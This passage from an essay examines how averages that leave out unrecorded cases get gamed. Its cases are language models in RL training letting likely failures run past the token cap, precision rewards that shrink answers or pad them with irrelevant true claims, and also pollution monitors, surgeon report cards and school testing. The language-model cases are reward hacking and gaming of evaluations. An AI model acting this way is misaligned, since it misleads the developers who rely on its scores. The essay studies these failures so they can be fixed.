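The gain from Adv-Mask-Before also disappeared when the model could write longer responses. He and colleagues tested all three versions on AIME 2024 with a 32K-token cap, which few responses reach, and found the same accuracy for each. They suggest that increasing truncation may have left too few usable responses for training with Adv-Mask-Before.

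Scoring truncated responses as failures also had the benefit of shortening responses. In the first stage of training their mathematics model, the average response fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with little change in accuracy at 32K. Both length and accuracy increased when they raised the cap in later stages, so the early pressure to be brief had done no lasting harm. They left masking out of their final recipe.

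### How truncation can grow without a gradient

An obvious objection to calling this reward hacking is that training never reinforces a masked response, because its advantage is zero, so it is hard to see how a model could learn to produce more such responses.

The answer is that training also pushes other responses down. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when an update makes a wrong answer less likely, something else must become more likely, and that can include running into the cap. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, of which two are right, two are wrong and four are truncated. The three variants give these advantages:

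| | No-Adv-Mask | Adv-Mask-Before | Adv-Mask-After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right answer | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Each truncated response | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the four finished responses | +2.31 | 0 | +2.31 |
| Reward that a truncated response in effect receives | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last row follows from the fact that a response has an advantage of zero when its reward equals the average. Adv-Mask-Before therefore treats a truncated response as if it had earned 0.50, the average of the finished responses, and Adv-Mask-After treats it as if it had earned 0.25, the average of all eight. Under either kind of masking, a model does better by hitting the cap than by giving a wrong answer.

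The row of totals helps explain why the two kinds of masking behaved differently. Neither gives truncated responses a gradient, but Adv-Mask-After pushes up the probability of finished responses overall, which works against truncation. Under Adv-Mask-Before, the upward and downward pushes on finished responses cancel out.

### Dropping likely failures, or drift

Truncation could have grown in two ways. In the first, the model gains by not finishing attempts that are likely to fail. Suppose it makes 100 attempts at a question. In 50 of them the working goes smoothly, and it gets the right answer 45 times. In the other 50 it gets stuck and guesses, and it guesses right 10 times. Its overall accuracy is 55%.

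A guess is right only 20% of the time, which is below the average of 55%, so Adv-Mask-Before makes guessing less likely when the model is stuck. The model can instead keep working until it reaches the cap. If it does this in all 50 stuck attempts, the recorded average rises to 45 out of 50, or 90%, while overall accuracy falls to 45%. He and colleagues observed the same changes, and no truncated response ever received a gradient. If truncated responses counted as failures, the model would do better to guess, since it would then have a 20% chance of being right instead of no chance.

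Adv-Mask-After has a milder form of the same fault. It discourages an attempt only if the attempt's chance of success is below overall accuracy, and that threshold falls as truncation increases.

The second possibility is that response length drifts upward. Scoring truncated responses as failures constantly pushes a model to be brief, and masking them removes that pressure. Responses may then get longer for another reason, for example because longer working tends to produce more right answers among the responses that finish. As the typical length approaches the cap, more responses exceed it, and overall accuracy falls because each of those scores zero.

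Drift can also raise the accuracy of finished responses. Hard questions usually need more working, so as responses get longer, a growing share of the finished ones are answers to easy questions. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same question, so it doesn't reward a model for leaving hard questions unfinished in general. If accuracy rose because the mix of questions changed, the rise would be a side effect of longer responses.

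The ablation does not settle which of these happened, and both may have contributed. The equal accuracy at 32K suggests that the gain at 8K came largely from which responses finished rather than from better reasoning, but both explanations predict that. A more useful test would be to let the truncated responses continue to 32K and grade them. If the model was letting likely failures run past the limit, these responses should be right much less often than finished responses to the same questions, and the gap should widen during training, whereas it should stay about the same if length merely drifted.

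### The case for masking

Masking has produced better models in several other experiments. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model in stages with caps of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K. At each stage, they compared masking truncated responses with failing them, starting from the same model, and tested the resulting models with a 32K cap. Masking clearly helped at the 8K stage, where about 30% of responses were initially truncated. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K.

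At 32K, marking truncated responses as failures worked better than masking them. It gave 71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024, and 48.0% against 45.1% on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. The AIME difference is small, given that Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of such a score at 0.7 points. The programming difference is more convincing, and it remained when they allowed 64K tokens at test time.

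The pattern makes sense if the kind of response that gets truncated changes as the cap rises. Under a low cap, many truncated responses would have been right with more tokens, so marking them wrong trains the model against sound reasoning. A response that is still going after 32K tokens is less likely to be close to an answer. *DAPO* notes that excessively long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words. Masking these responses removes a penalty that they should receive.

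This doesn't explain why He and colleagues found no benefit from masking at 8K when Liu and colleagues did. The two groups started from different models, and Liu and colleagues used relatively easy questions in their first stage. Truncation also may not have kept increasing in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They report that average response length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 during the 8K stage. That run probably used masking, since masking was their better setting. If it did, masking does not always lead to longer responses.

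A compromise is to mask only some truncated responses. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained programming models with a rule that masks a response only if it meets four conditions: it reaches the cap, it has not given a wrong answer, its last 128 tokens do not repeat the 128 before them, and a random draw selects it. The advantage is

A = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation) × (1 − 1{all four conditions hold}),

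where the mean includes every response, as in Adv-Mask-After. If the draw selects 30% of the responses that meet the other conditions, each of them in effect receives 30% of the overall average as its reward. This is still more than a wrong answer gets.

Li and colleagues found that masking a larger share made responses lengthen faster and settle closer to the cap, though masking 30% lengthened them about as fast as masking everything. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then declined, while partial masking gave steadier training and a better final result. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained at 4K and tested at 8K scored 24.0% on LiveCodeBench v6 with their complete method, against 20.4% with a version of DAPO without masking. Their method also changed how the randomness of the model's sampling was set, so masking may account for only part of the gain.

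Other developers mask more than truncated text. In *IMAgent*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to answer questions about several images by zooming in on details and looking at images again. They masked every attempt that ran too long, used too many rounds of tools or ended without an answer. When they removed the mask, accuracy on their own multi-image test fell from 49.2% to 46.2%, which they attribute to the model giving up on long sequences of tool use. But an agent can end without an answer long before it reaches any cap, so this mask gives it an easier way to keep a failure from being counted, though the test scores don't show whether the agent did this.

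### Rewards for factual precision

A language model can also affect what gets graded by choosing what to say. Developers who want factual answers often reward *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that are true. An automatic checker such as VeriScore splits the answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. If we count every fact the answer could have included as a case, only the claims it makes are recorded, and the score leaves out everything the model didn't mention.

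A model can therefore raise its precision by making fewer claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and six are true. If the model drops the four it rates least likely to be true, and one of those was true, its precision rises from 60% to 83%. Removing the three false claims helps the reader, whereas hiding a dirty room leaves it dirty. But the reader also loses a true claim, and precision does not measure that loss.

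#### Whether answers got shorter

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They had an eight-billion-parameter model write ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model to imitate it. Average precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This training also taught the model a new format with explicit reasoning, so selection may not explain the whole drop.

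An answer can be shorter without being less informative. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark which steps of their reasoning were reliable and to build the answer mainly from those. Answers became 56% to 63% shorter but scored higher on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims. On the same measure, reinforcement learning with either of two factuality rewards changed the average score by −0.9 to +6.6 points across four models.

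Reinforcement learning also had a different effect from selection in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They warn that training for precision alone can make a model's answers much shorter and less detailed. But in their published comparison, the model trained on the precision term alone made more supported claims per answer than the original model (30.0 versus 23.5) and fewer unsupported ones (10.1 versus 22.1). The total number of claims fell by about 12%.

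The reward formula may be one reason. For an answer with *T* claims, *F* of them supported, the reward was *F*/(*T* + 1). The extra 1 prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. One supported claim scores 0.50, while ten score 0.91. The formula therefore gave the model less incentive to state only one safe fact than pure precision would have.

#### What the detail and relevance terms changed

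The answers also got worse as judged by a separate language model, which compared each one with the original model's answer to the same question and preferred the new answer only 43.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that some of the facts in the new answers were less relevant to the question.

They then tried adding two terms to the reward. A detail term, λ log(1 + *F*), pays for more supported claims. A relevance term adds 0.1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's. The results were as follows:

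| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

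Rewarding detail but not relevance gave the highest precision and the least preferred answers. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more statements that were true but general and less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

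An agent can raise its average by adding easy cases that score above it, such as general truths, as well as by hiding failures that score below it. The relevance term mostly fixed this problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. When the weight on detail was ten times larger, the term was too weak, and the judge again preferred the original model's answers more than half the time.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method and four others. When they trained with Chen and colleagues' method for a tenth of the original steps, precision improved only slightly, and supported claims fell slightly, from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography. A run this short is weak evidence about the full method. They did confirm that the method's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance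 term included.

Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model they trained this way. But the figure was between 36% and 46% for every method that gave long answers, so the training may not have caused them. The figure is probably also too high, because two of the researchers checked the automatic filter and found it was right about only 55% of the claims it marked as irrelevant.

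Amatya and colleagues found the clearest effect of leaving cases out when they scored a different method, FAITH. Its developers had trained it largely on short-answer questions, and it often gave one-word replies to requests that called for a long answer. On one set of such requests, it averaged 0.1 claims per answer. FAITH scored 0.101 if answers with no claims counted as zero precision, but 0.781 if those answers were left out. The untrained model, which made about 29 claims per answer, scored 0.618.

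## Leaving unrecorded cases out: air monitors, surgeons and schools

Governments also publish averages that leave out unrecorded cases, and use them to penalize counties, rank surgeons and grade schools. The people being evaluated often have some control over which cases are recorded. The evidence is harder to interpret than in a training experiment, because nobody can rerun a state's hospitals under a different rule, and a surgeon or head teacher may have good reasons for a decision that also improves a score.

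### Monitors switched off on bad days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on outdoor air pollution. State and local governments run the monitors that show whether a county meets those limits, and they bear many of the consequences when it doesn't. According to *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021), these can include more inspections, a requirement that new factories use the cleanest technology regardless of cost, and a freeze on almost all highway projects and grants. One of the limits during the paper's study period, 2001 to 2013, was a three-year average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air.

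A day without a reading doesn't count towards that average, so a local government that expects high pollution can improve its record by not sampling that day. This is hard to detect because the skipped days have no readings.

In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, the economists Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) avoided this problem by using local governments' own forecasts. When a local government expects bad air, it issues a public alert, which stays on file whether or not the monitor runs. If monitors break down for reasons unconnected with pollution, they should be off about as often on alert days as on other days, so the economists tested whether shutdowns coincided with alerts.

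Mu and colleagues applied the test to a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, which had drawn suspicion by shutting down during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. At the usual 5% threshold, about 65 of 1,300 honestly run monitors would look suspicious by chance. To account for this, they used statistical tools designed for large numbers of tests. Chance is also a less likely explanation for a cluster in one city than for a single odd monitor.

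The best innocent explanation is probably the weather. A heatwave can worsen air quality and might also disable equipment or cut the power, so shutdowns could coincide with alerts even if nobody shut the monitors down deliberately. But heat should affect similar monitors in similar climates whether or not their county is close to a limit. Comparing counties that are close to a limit with others in similar climates that aren't would help to separate breakdowns from deliberate shutdowns.

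A 33% drop in sampling on alert days can have a fairly small effect on a yearly average. Suppose the air averages 10 micrograms on 335 ordinary days and 30 on 30 alert days, and the monitor samples 90% of the ordinary days but only 60% of the alert days. The true average is 11.6 and the recorded average is 11.1, a difference that matters only to a county near the limit. A limit on the worst day of the period, such as the one for coarser particles, is easier to evade, because shutting the monitor off on that one day replaces the maximum with the second-highest reading.

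Mu and colleagues assess two remedies: filling the gaps with estimates, by a method called geometric imputation, and remote sensing, for example by satellite. Either would remove most of the gain from a shutdown if the value assigned to a missing day were close to the real pollution level. Since alerts are public, the EPA could also give alert-day readings extra weight, as the company did with hard jobs in the 100-job example. In the air-monitor example, weights of 1/0.6 for alert days and 1/0.9 for other days would restore the true average of 11.6, provided that officials don't choose the dirtiest alert days to skip.

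### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many particle monitors are scheduled to run only on some days, because staff have to collect each filter and send it to a laboratory. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site would cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled every sixth day and $41,000 if it sampled daily. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of monitors followed the one-in-six-day schedule. The EPA publishes the calendar before each year begins, so anyone can look up which days will count.

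Zou used satellite data to check the other five days. A NASA satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight particles block, which gives an estimate of how many are in the air above each ten-kilometre square. He compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties over 13 years. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. It was level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, monitored day.

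The gap exceeded 7% when the county's particle readings had been above the annual limit the previous month, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

A six-day cycle is hard to explain innocently, because weather doesn't follow one and the monitored day keeps moving through the week. Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the monitoring schedule. There was no gap at sites that sampled every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed during the study, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the monitor was gone.

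After the closures, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. If factories had been postponing polluting work to unmonitored days, those days should then have become cleaner. It seems instead that someone had been cutting pollution on monitored days, mostly when the county was at risk of breaking the limit.

Shutting down the Jersey City monitor removes a day from the record without changing the air. Under the six-day schedule, the readings are accurate for every day covered, and the air is cleaner on those days. Local governments can't choose which days go unmonitored, so premise 2 of the argument, that behaviour affects what gets recorded, does not strictly hold. This is closer to the absent supervisor game, in which the agent could see whether anyone was watching. If pollution is 98.4 on the one day in six that is monitored and 100 on the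 other five, the recorded average is 98.4 and the true average is 99.7. The record understates pollution, but residents still breathe slightly less of it than they would if nobody had responded to the schedule.

Factories are unlikely to have organized this. The EPA penalizes counties, not individual plants, and factories don't usually have last month's readings. Local governments do, and they can issue public alerts asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 alerts and found that governments were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, which amounts to about 100 extra alerts. Earlier research found that such alerts cut traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3% to 3.5%. Alerts on dirty days are reasonable public health advice, but officials failed to issue them on some unmonitored days that were equally dirty.

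This result also makes the Jersey City finding harder to dismiss. If governments issue more alerts on scheduled sampling days, monitors that follow the schedule should have more readings on alert days than on other days.

The response depended on how easily local industry could reschedule its work. Counties with many wood-product factories were especially likely to have large gaps. These factories run at about 60% of capacity, so they can move work from one day to another, whereas slowing down for a day would be expensive for a coal plant that runs day and night.

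Coal plants may have another option, however, which is to emit more when the wind carries pollution away from the nearest air monitor. Sun (2025), in *Go with the Wind*, compared their emissions with wind direction between 2011 and 2022, using daily data from smokestack sensors. The plants emitted 0.8% more sulphur dioxide for each standard deviation by which the wind became more favourable in this way. They burned no more fuel, which suggests that they had partly turned off their pollution controls. The effect rose to 1.19% where the plant and monitor were in the same state, and was not statistically significant where they were in different states. Natural gas plants, which are cleaner, showed no such response.

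The percentage change in emissions is about half of Zou's. But it occurred around automated monitors that were not on a six-day calendar, so more frequent sampling does not eliminate every gap. It does help with the calendar, since Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, at sites that sampled every third day. He recommends continuous monitors and doubts that a random schedule would be practical, because the filters take so much staff time and an annual list of random dates might leak.

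### Death rates that count only the patients treated

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery of the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania started publishing both that November. The rates cover only patients who had the operation, and surgeons have a large say in who has it. If a surgeon turns a patient away, whether that patient lives or dies doesn't affect the surgeon's rate.

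Suppose 100 people need a bypass. Ninety are moderately ill, and 2% of them will die if they have the operation. The other ten are severely ill; 20% will die with the operation and 40% without it. A surgeon who accepts everyone has a death rate of 3.8%. A surgeon who turns away the ten sickest has a death rate of 2%, but the expected number of deaths among the 100 rises from 3.8 to 5.8.

Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. If the adjustment were perfect, surgeons would get full credit for difficult cases and gain nothing by refusing them. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why surgeons still have an incentive to refuse such cases. Surgeons can see things about a patient that the state's database leaves out. Weak surgeons may also do relatively badly on the sickest patients, so they become harder to tell apart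 from good surgeons if they avoid those patients. Luck also affects results more among very sick patients, so a surgeon who fears landing at the bottom of the table may not want to risk treating them, even if the adjustment is right on average.

#### Counting everyone with a heart attack

Several early studies credited New York's report cards with a large fall in deaths, but they covered only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to study patients who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Surgeons couldn't select these patients, because a heart attack is an emergency and most people go to the nearest hospital and appear in the data whatever happens next. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change over the same years in other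 states.

| Group | Measure | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | Hospital use in the year before surgery | About 4–5% lower |
| Bypass patients | Deaths within a year | About 1 point lower |
| All heart attack patients | Deaths within a year | 0.45 points higher |
| Heart attack patients with a hospital stay in the previous year | Return to hospital with heart failure | About 2 points higher |

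Surgeons were performing bypasses on healthier patients than before, which by itself would lower the published death rate. The rise in deaths among all heart attack patients is weak evidence, since about a third of these patients died within a year and the increase of 0.45 points was at best marginally significant. The increase in heart failure among the sicker patients is more convincing. It remained when the comparison included only three neighbouring states, and when the analysis allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own long-term trend.

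Surgeons also performed more bypasses, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, language models trained to make factual claims similarly raised their precision by adding true statements that were easy to get right.

The report cards did some good too. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured only the first few years, and that over a longer period poor surgeons might leave the field and others might improve.

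#### Whether the missing procedures would have helped

Later studies examined percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon and usually leaves a small tube, or stent, to hold it open. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare heart attack patients in three states that published death rates after PCI with those in seven that did not. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had the procedure, against 42.7% in the others. Among patients in cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock, an often fatal condition in which the heart can't pump enough blood, the figures were 41.5% and 46.7%. Overall death rates were no different between the two groups of states.

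According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012), the researchers accepted that doctors might have been avoiding risk but also suggested that some of the missing procedures would have been futile or unnecessary. The American College of Cardiology's commentary, *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012), adds that bypass surgery had increased as PCI declined, so some patients may have received a more suitable treatment. If these explanations accounted for the whole decline in PCI, the overall death rate would be unchanged, which is what Joynt and colleagues found.

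In *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015) compared 84,121 heart attack patients of all ages in two states with public reporting and six without it between 2005 and 2011. After adjustment for illness, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% higher overall in the reporting states. They were 29% lower for patients who had PCI and 30% higher for those who did not.

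The first two figures could arise without anyone being worse off. If doctors stop treating the sickest patients with PCI, those patients move from the treated group to the untreated one. The treated group then looks healthier, and the untreated group can look sicker if the new patients are more ill than those already in it. But moving patients between groups can't change the combined death rate, so the third figure must have another cause. Either some patients didn't get a procedure that would have saved them, or the reporting states differed in some way that the adjustment didn't account for.

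The American College of Cardiology also points out that doctors in reporting states probably record their patients' illnesses more fully. Fuller records would make patients look sicker and so reduce the adjusted death rate, which doesn't explain the higher rate that Waldo and colleagues found.

Massachusetts began reporting during the period that Joynt and colleagues studied. Before reporting, 44.2% of its patients in shock or cardiac arrest had PCI, compared with 36.6% in non-reporting states. Afterwards, the figures were 43.9% and 44.8%. The rate in Massachusetts barely changed, while the rate in non-reporting states rose. Reporting may have made Massachusetts doctors cautious about a risky procedure, but it could also be that they were already treating most of the patients who stood to benefit.

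Surveys of surgeons give more direct evidence, though they show what surgeons expect to do rather than what they did. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026), a review, describes a survey in which 66% of heart surgeons in New York said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published death rates for bypass surgery but not for torn aorta repair. Futility can't explain that answer, because the question specified that both patients were equally risky.

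Some of the refused procedures would probably have been futile, and refusing those may have been good care. But the published rate rewards a refusal equally whether the patient was beyond help or could have survived. Deaths after PCI are a poor guide to a doctor's skill. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI*, a review of 1,163 deaths in one state, cites earlier findings that such deaths rarely result from a complication of the procedure and mostly reflect how ill the patients were. A hospital can therefore change its rate considerably by changing which patients it treats.

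Reviews of public reporting across health care have been more favorable. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) summarizes them as suggesting a mostly positive effect on outcomes, though the results of individual studies vary widely. A study that counts only patients who had the procedure adds little support, because the choice of which patients to treat can produce the improvement by itself.

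#### When New York stopped counting patients in shock

In 2006, New York responded to these concerns by excluding patients with a heart attack and cardiogenic shock from its published PCI death rates, first as a trial and then permanently from 2008. In 2010, it also began excluding some patients in a coma after cardiac arrest (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017, *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*).

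This also leaves cases out, but the state decides which ones, and it leaves them out whether or not the doctor operates. A doctor who treats a patient in shock no longer risks a worse score, so refusing brings no advantage. But the score no longer shows how well hospitals treat these patients, and hospitals would gain by describing a borderline patient as being in shock.

McCabe and colleagues compared 45,977 patients in shock before and after the change, in New York and four other states. Use of PCI rose by 28% in New York and by 9% in the other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). The adjusted risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and by 9% elsewhere.

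Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, compared New York with Michigan, which had never published the death rates, and got a different result. The share of shock patients who had PCI rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in New York and from 41.2% to 57.8% in Michigan, so New York fell further behind after the change. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results.

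The estimated effect of the exclusion therefore depends heavily on which states are used to estimate what New York would have done without it. Both studies found that New York continued to use PCI less than the comparison states. Doctors may have stayed cautious out of habit, or the state may have had other reasons for using it less.

Dranove and colleagues suggest going further and scoring hospitals on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who had a given procedure. If a hospital refused surgery to a heart attack patient, that patient would still count in its average. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in the 1990s, and the researchers found no robust sign that doctors there had become more selective. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because those report cards relied on less detailed data and may have had little influence.

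### Pupils whose scores do not count

A school can raise its average test score by exempting the pupils who do worst. If 100 pupils average 60 points and the school exempts five who would have averaged 30, its average rises to 61.6, although no pupil has learned more.

Florida gave schools this opportunity when it introduced the Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test in the 1996–97 school year. A school's results included pupils with speech or language impairments and those taught at home or in hospital, but not pupils in the other disability categories, including specific learning disabilities. School staff had considerable discretion over each pupil's category.

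In *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), Figlio and Getzler followed pupils in six large Florida counties from 1991 to 1999, using more than four million yearly records. They compared each pupil with the same pupil in other years, so permanent differences between children could not explain the result. They estimated that the test increased a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category by 5.6 percentage points.

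That figure is probably too high. The overall share of pupils in exempt categories rose by two points, from 8.8% in the last year before the test to 10.8% in 1998–99, and it had already been rising. For the two counties where they also had earlier test scores, the researchers allowed for separate trends among poorer and better-off pupils. Their estimate was then 2.8 points for pupils poor enough to receive free lunches and 1.2 points for the rest.

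The timing of the increase is better evidence than its size. Fourth grade was the first year in which results had consequences for a school. Among poorer pupils with no exempt disability in third grade, the share who entered an exempt category the next year rose from 3.3% to 3.8% after the test began. The share did not change significantly among better-off pupils or in the other elementary grades. A general trend towards diagnosing more disabilities should have shown up in those grades too.

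Schools may have reclassified some pupils because Florida had been giving too few children special education and the test helped teachers notice who needed it. Figlio and Getzler acknowledge that some children may have benefited. But they also found that low scorers who already had a disability became more likely to move from a category that counted to one that didn't. Noticing who needed help doesn't explain these moves, because the children's teachers already knew, although a more accurate diagnosis could explain some of the moves. Schools with many poor pupils, which had more to fear from the results, also reclassified more children.

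Special education costs about 1.9 times as much per pupil as ordinary teaching, so exempting pupils by placing them there is expensive. It can also keep out children who need a place, because many states limit how many pupils each specialist may teach. Florida later gave schools a reason to hesitate by offering every pupil in special education a voucher, so a school could lose the pupil and their funding.

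Studies in Texas and Chicago found much the same behaviour. Figlio and Getzler describe a study by Cullen and Reback that focused on points in Texas's rating system where a slightly better result brought a much larger reward. Schools near such a point have the most to gain from keeping a few weak pupils out of the test, and Cullen and Reback found that schools did change which pupils took it in response. In Chicago, Jacob found that low achievers in struggling schools were the most likely to enter special education.

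A school can also remove a pupil from its results without changing a diagnosis. In 1999 a Virginia superintendent complained that the state's exams encouraged "higher dropout rates", because the pupils most likely to leave were usually poor test-takers.

Suspending a low-scoring pupil can hurt a school's results if the pupil misses preparation for a test, or help them if the pupil misses the test itself. Figlio and Getzler report that an early version of Figlio's research found fewer and shorter suspensions for low scorers in the weeks before Florida's exams. The published version, *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), compared pupils who were suspended over the same incident. Low scorers generally received longer suspensions than high scorers, and the difference grew around the test, but only in the grades that took it. Schools may have wanted low scorers to attend the lessons before the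 exam but miss the exam itself.

The No Child Left Behind Act of January 2002 ended the exemption that Florida's schools had used. Pupils with disabilities now had to take the tests and count towards the results, and schools had to test at least 95% of pupils in each group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would still have reasons to reclassify children. Classifying a weak pupil as disabled could entitle the pupil to extra time. The law also judged disabled pupils as a separate group, so a school could improve that group's results by classifying able children with mild dyslexia as disabled.

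## Paying a fixed amount for an unrecorded case

If Florida had credited every exempt pupil with 50 points instead of leaving those pupils out of a school's average, a school would have gained by exempting pupils it expected to score below 50 and lost by exempting pupils it expected to score above 50. This threshold would have stayed the same however many pupils the school exempted, unlike the recorded average.

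An agent often has to decide whether to put a case on record before it knows how the case will turn out. Suppose a recorded success pays *a*, a recorded failure pays *w*, and an unrecorded case pays a fixed amount *v*. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* can expect *pa* + (1 − *p*)*w* from a recorded attempt. This is more than *v* only if

*p* > (*v* − *w*) / (*a* − *w*).

Below that probability, the agent has an incentive to go unrecorded. If successes pay 1 and failures pay 0, the threshold is *v*. Policy B succeeded at one hard job in five, so any payment above 0.2 rewarded it for hiding its hard jobs.

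Evaluators often pay zero without deciding to, because a missing number adds nothing to a sum. Whether zero is a penalty or a prize depends on the other two payments:

| Success pays | Failure pays | Unrecorded case pays | Going unrecorded pays better if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% (never) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |

Adding the same number to the rewards for success, failure and an unrecorded case doesn't change the threshold. But if a developer subtracts 1 from only the rewards for success and failure, and unrecorded cases still count as zero, the threshold rises from 0% to 100%.

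### Zero reward after an episode ends

Programmers ran into this problem in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. Training is usually split into *episodes*, such as one attempt to reach a door, and the agent's score is the sum of its rewards at each step. Steps after the episode ends never happen, so they have no outcome to record, and the sum counts them as zero. But the agent can affect how many of these steps there are by ending the episode sooner or later.

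*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described how this distorts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular method. In GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with *D*. Some programmers computed the reward as −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative, so extra steps raise the score and the agent prolongs the episode. Others used log *D*, which is never positive, so extra steps lower the score and the agent ends the episode as soon as it can.

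In the smallest example, the expert moves from one square to a second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Under the positive formula, the step between the squares earns about 0.3 and the step to the goal about 0.477. Going back earns almost nothing, because the expert never does it. Each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. The expert's route scores 0.77, but an agent that reaches the second square, goes back once and then repeats the route scores 1.06, because it collects the reward for the first step twice.

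A perfect discriminator would not solve this. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) considered one that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and none for any other. They showed that an agent still gets more reward by looping forever just short of the goal than by reaching it, provided each step's reward counts at least 0.618 times as much as the previous step's. In practice this discount factor is usually close to 1.

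The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. They replaced the discriminator with a constant, *D* = 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward regardless of the demonstrations. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than it did by copying the expert's actions directly. It had learned to stay upright because that let it keep collecting rewards.

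In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the problem into two small tests, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep going in EarlyTerm+ and to stop at once in EarlyTerm−. They tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A researcher comparing methods on tasks of variable length could therefore get opposite results from two implementations of the same algorithm.

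Kostrikov and colleagues avoid counting the missing steps as zeros by adding an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for that state from the expert's demonstrations. If experts finish quickly, the agent earns a good reward for being in that state. In a test with a simulated robot arm and 600 human demonstrations, the arm failed completely under the positive formula alone but learned quickly once the ended state had its own reward.

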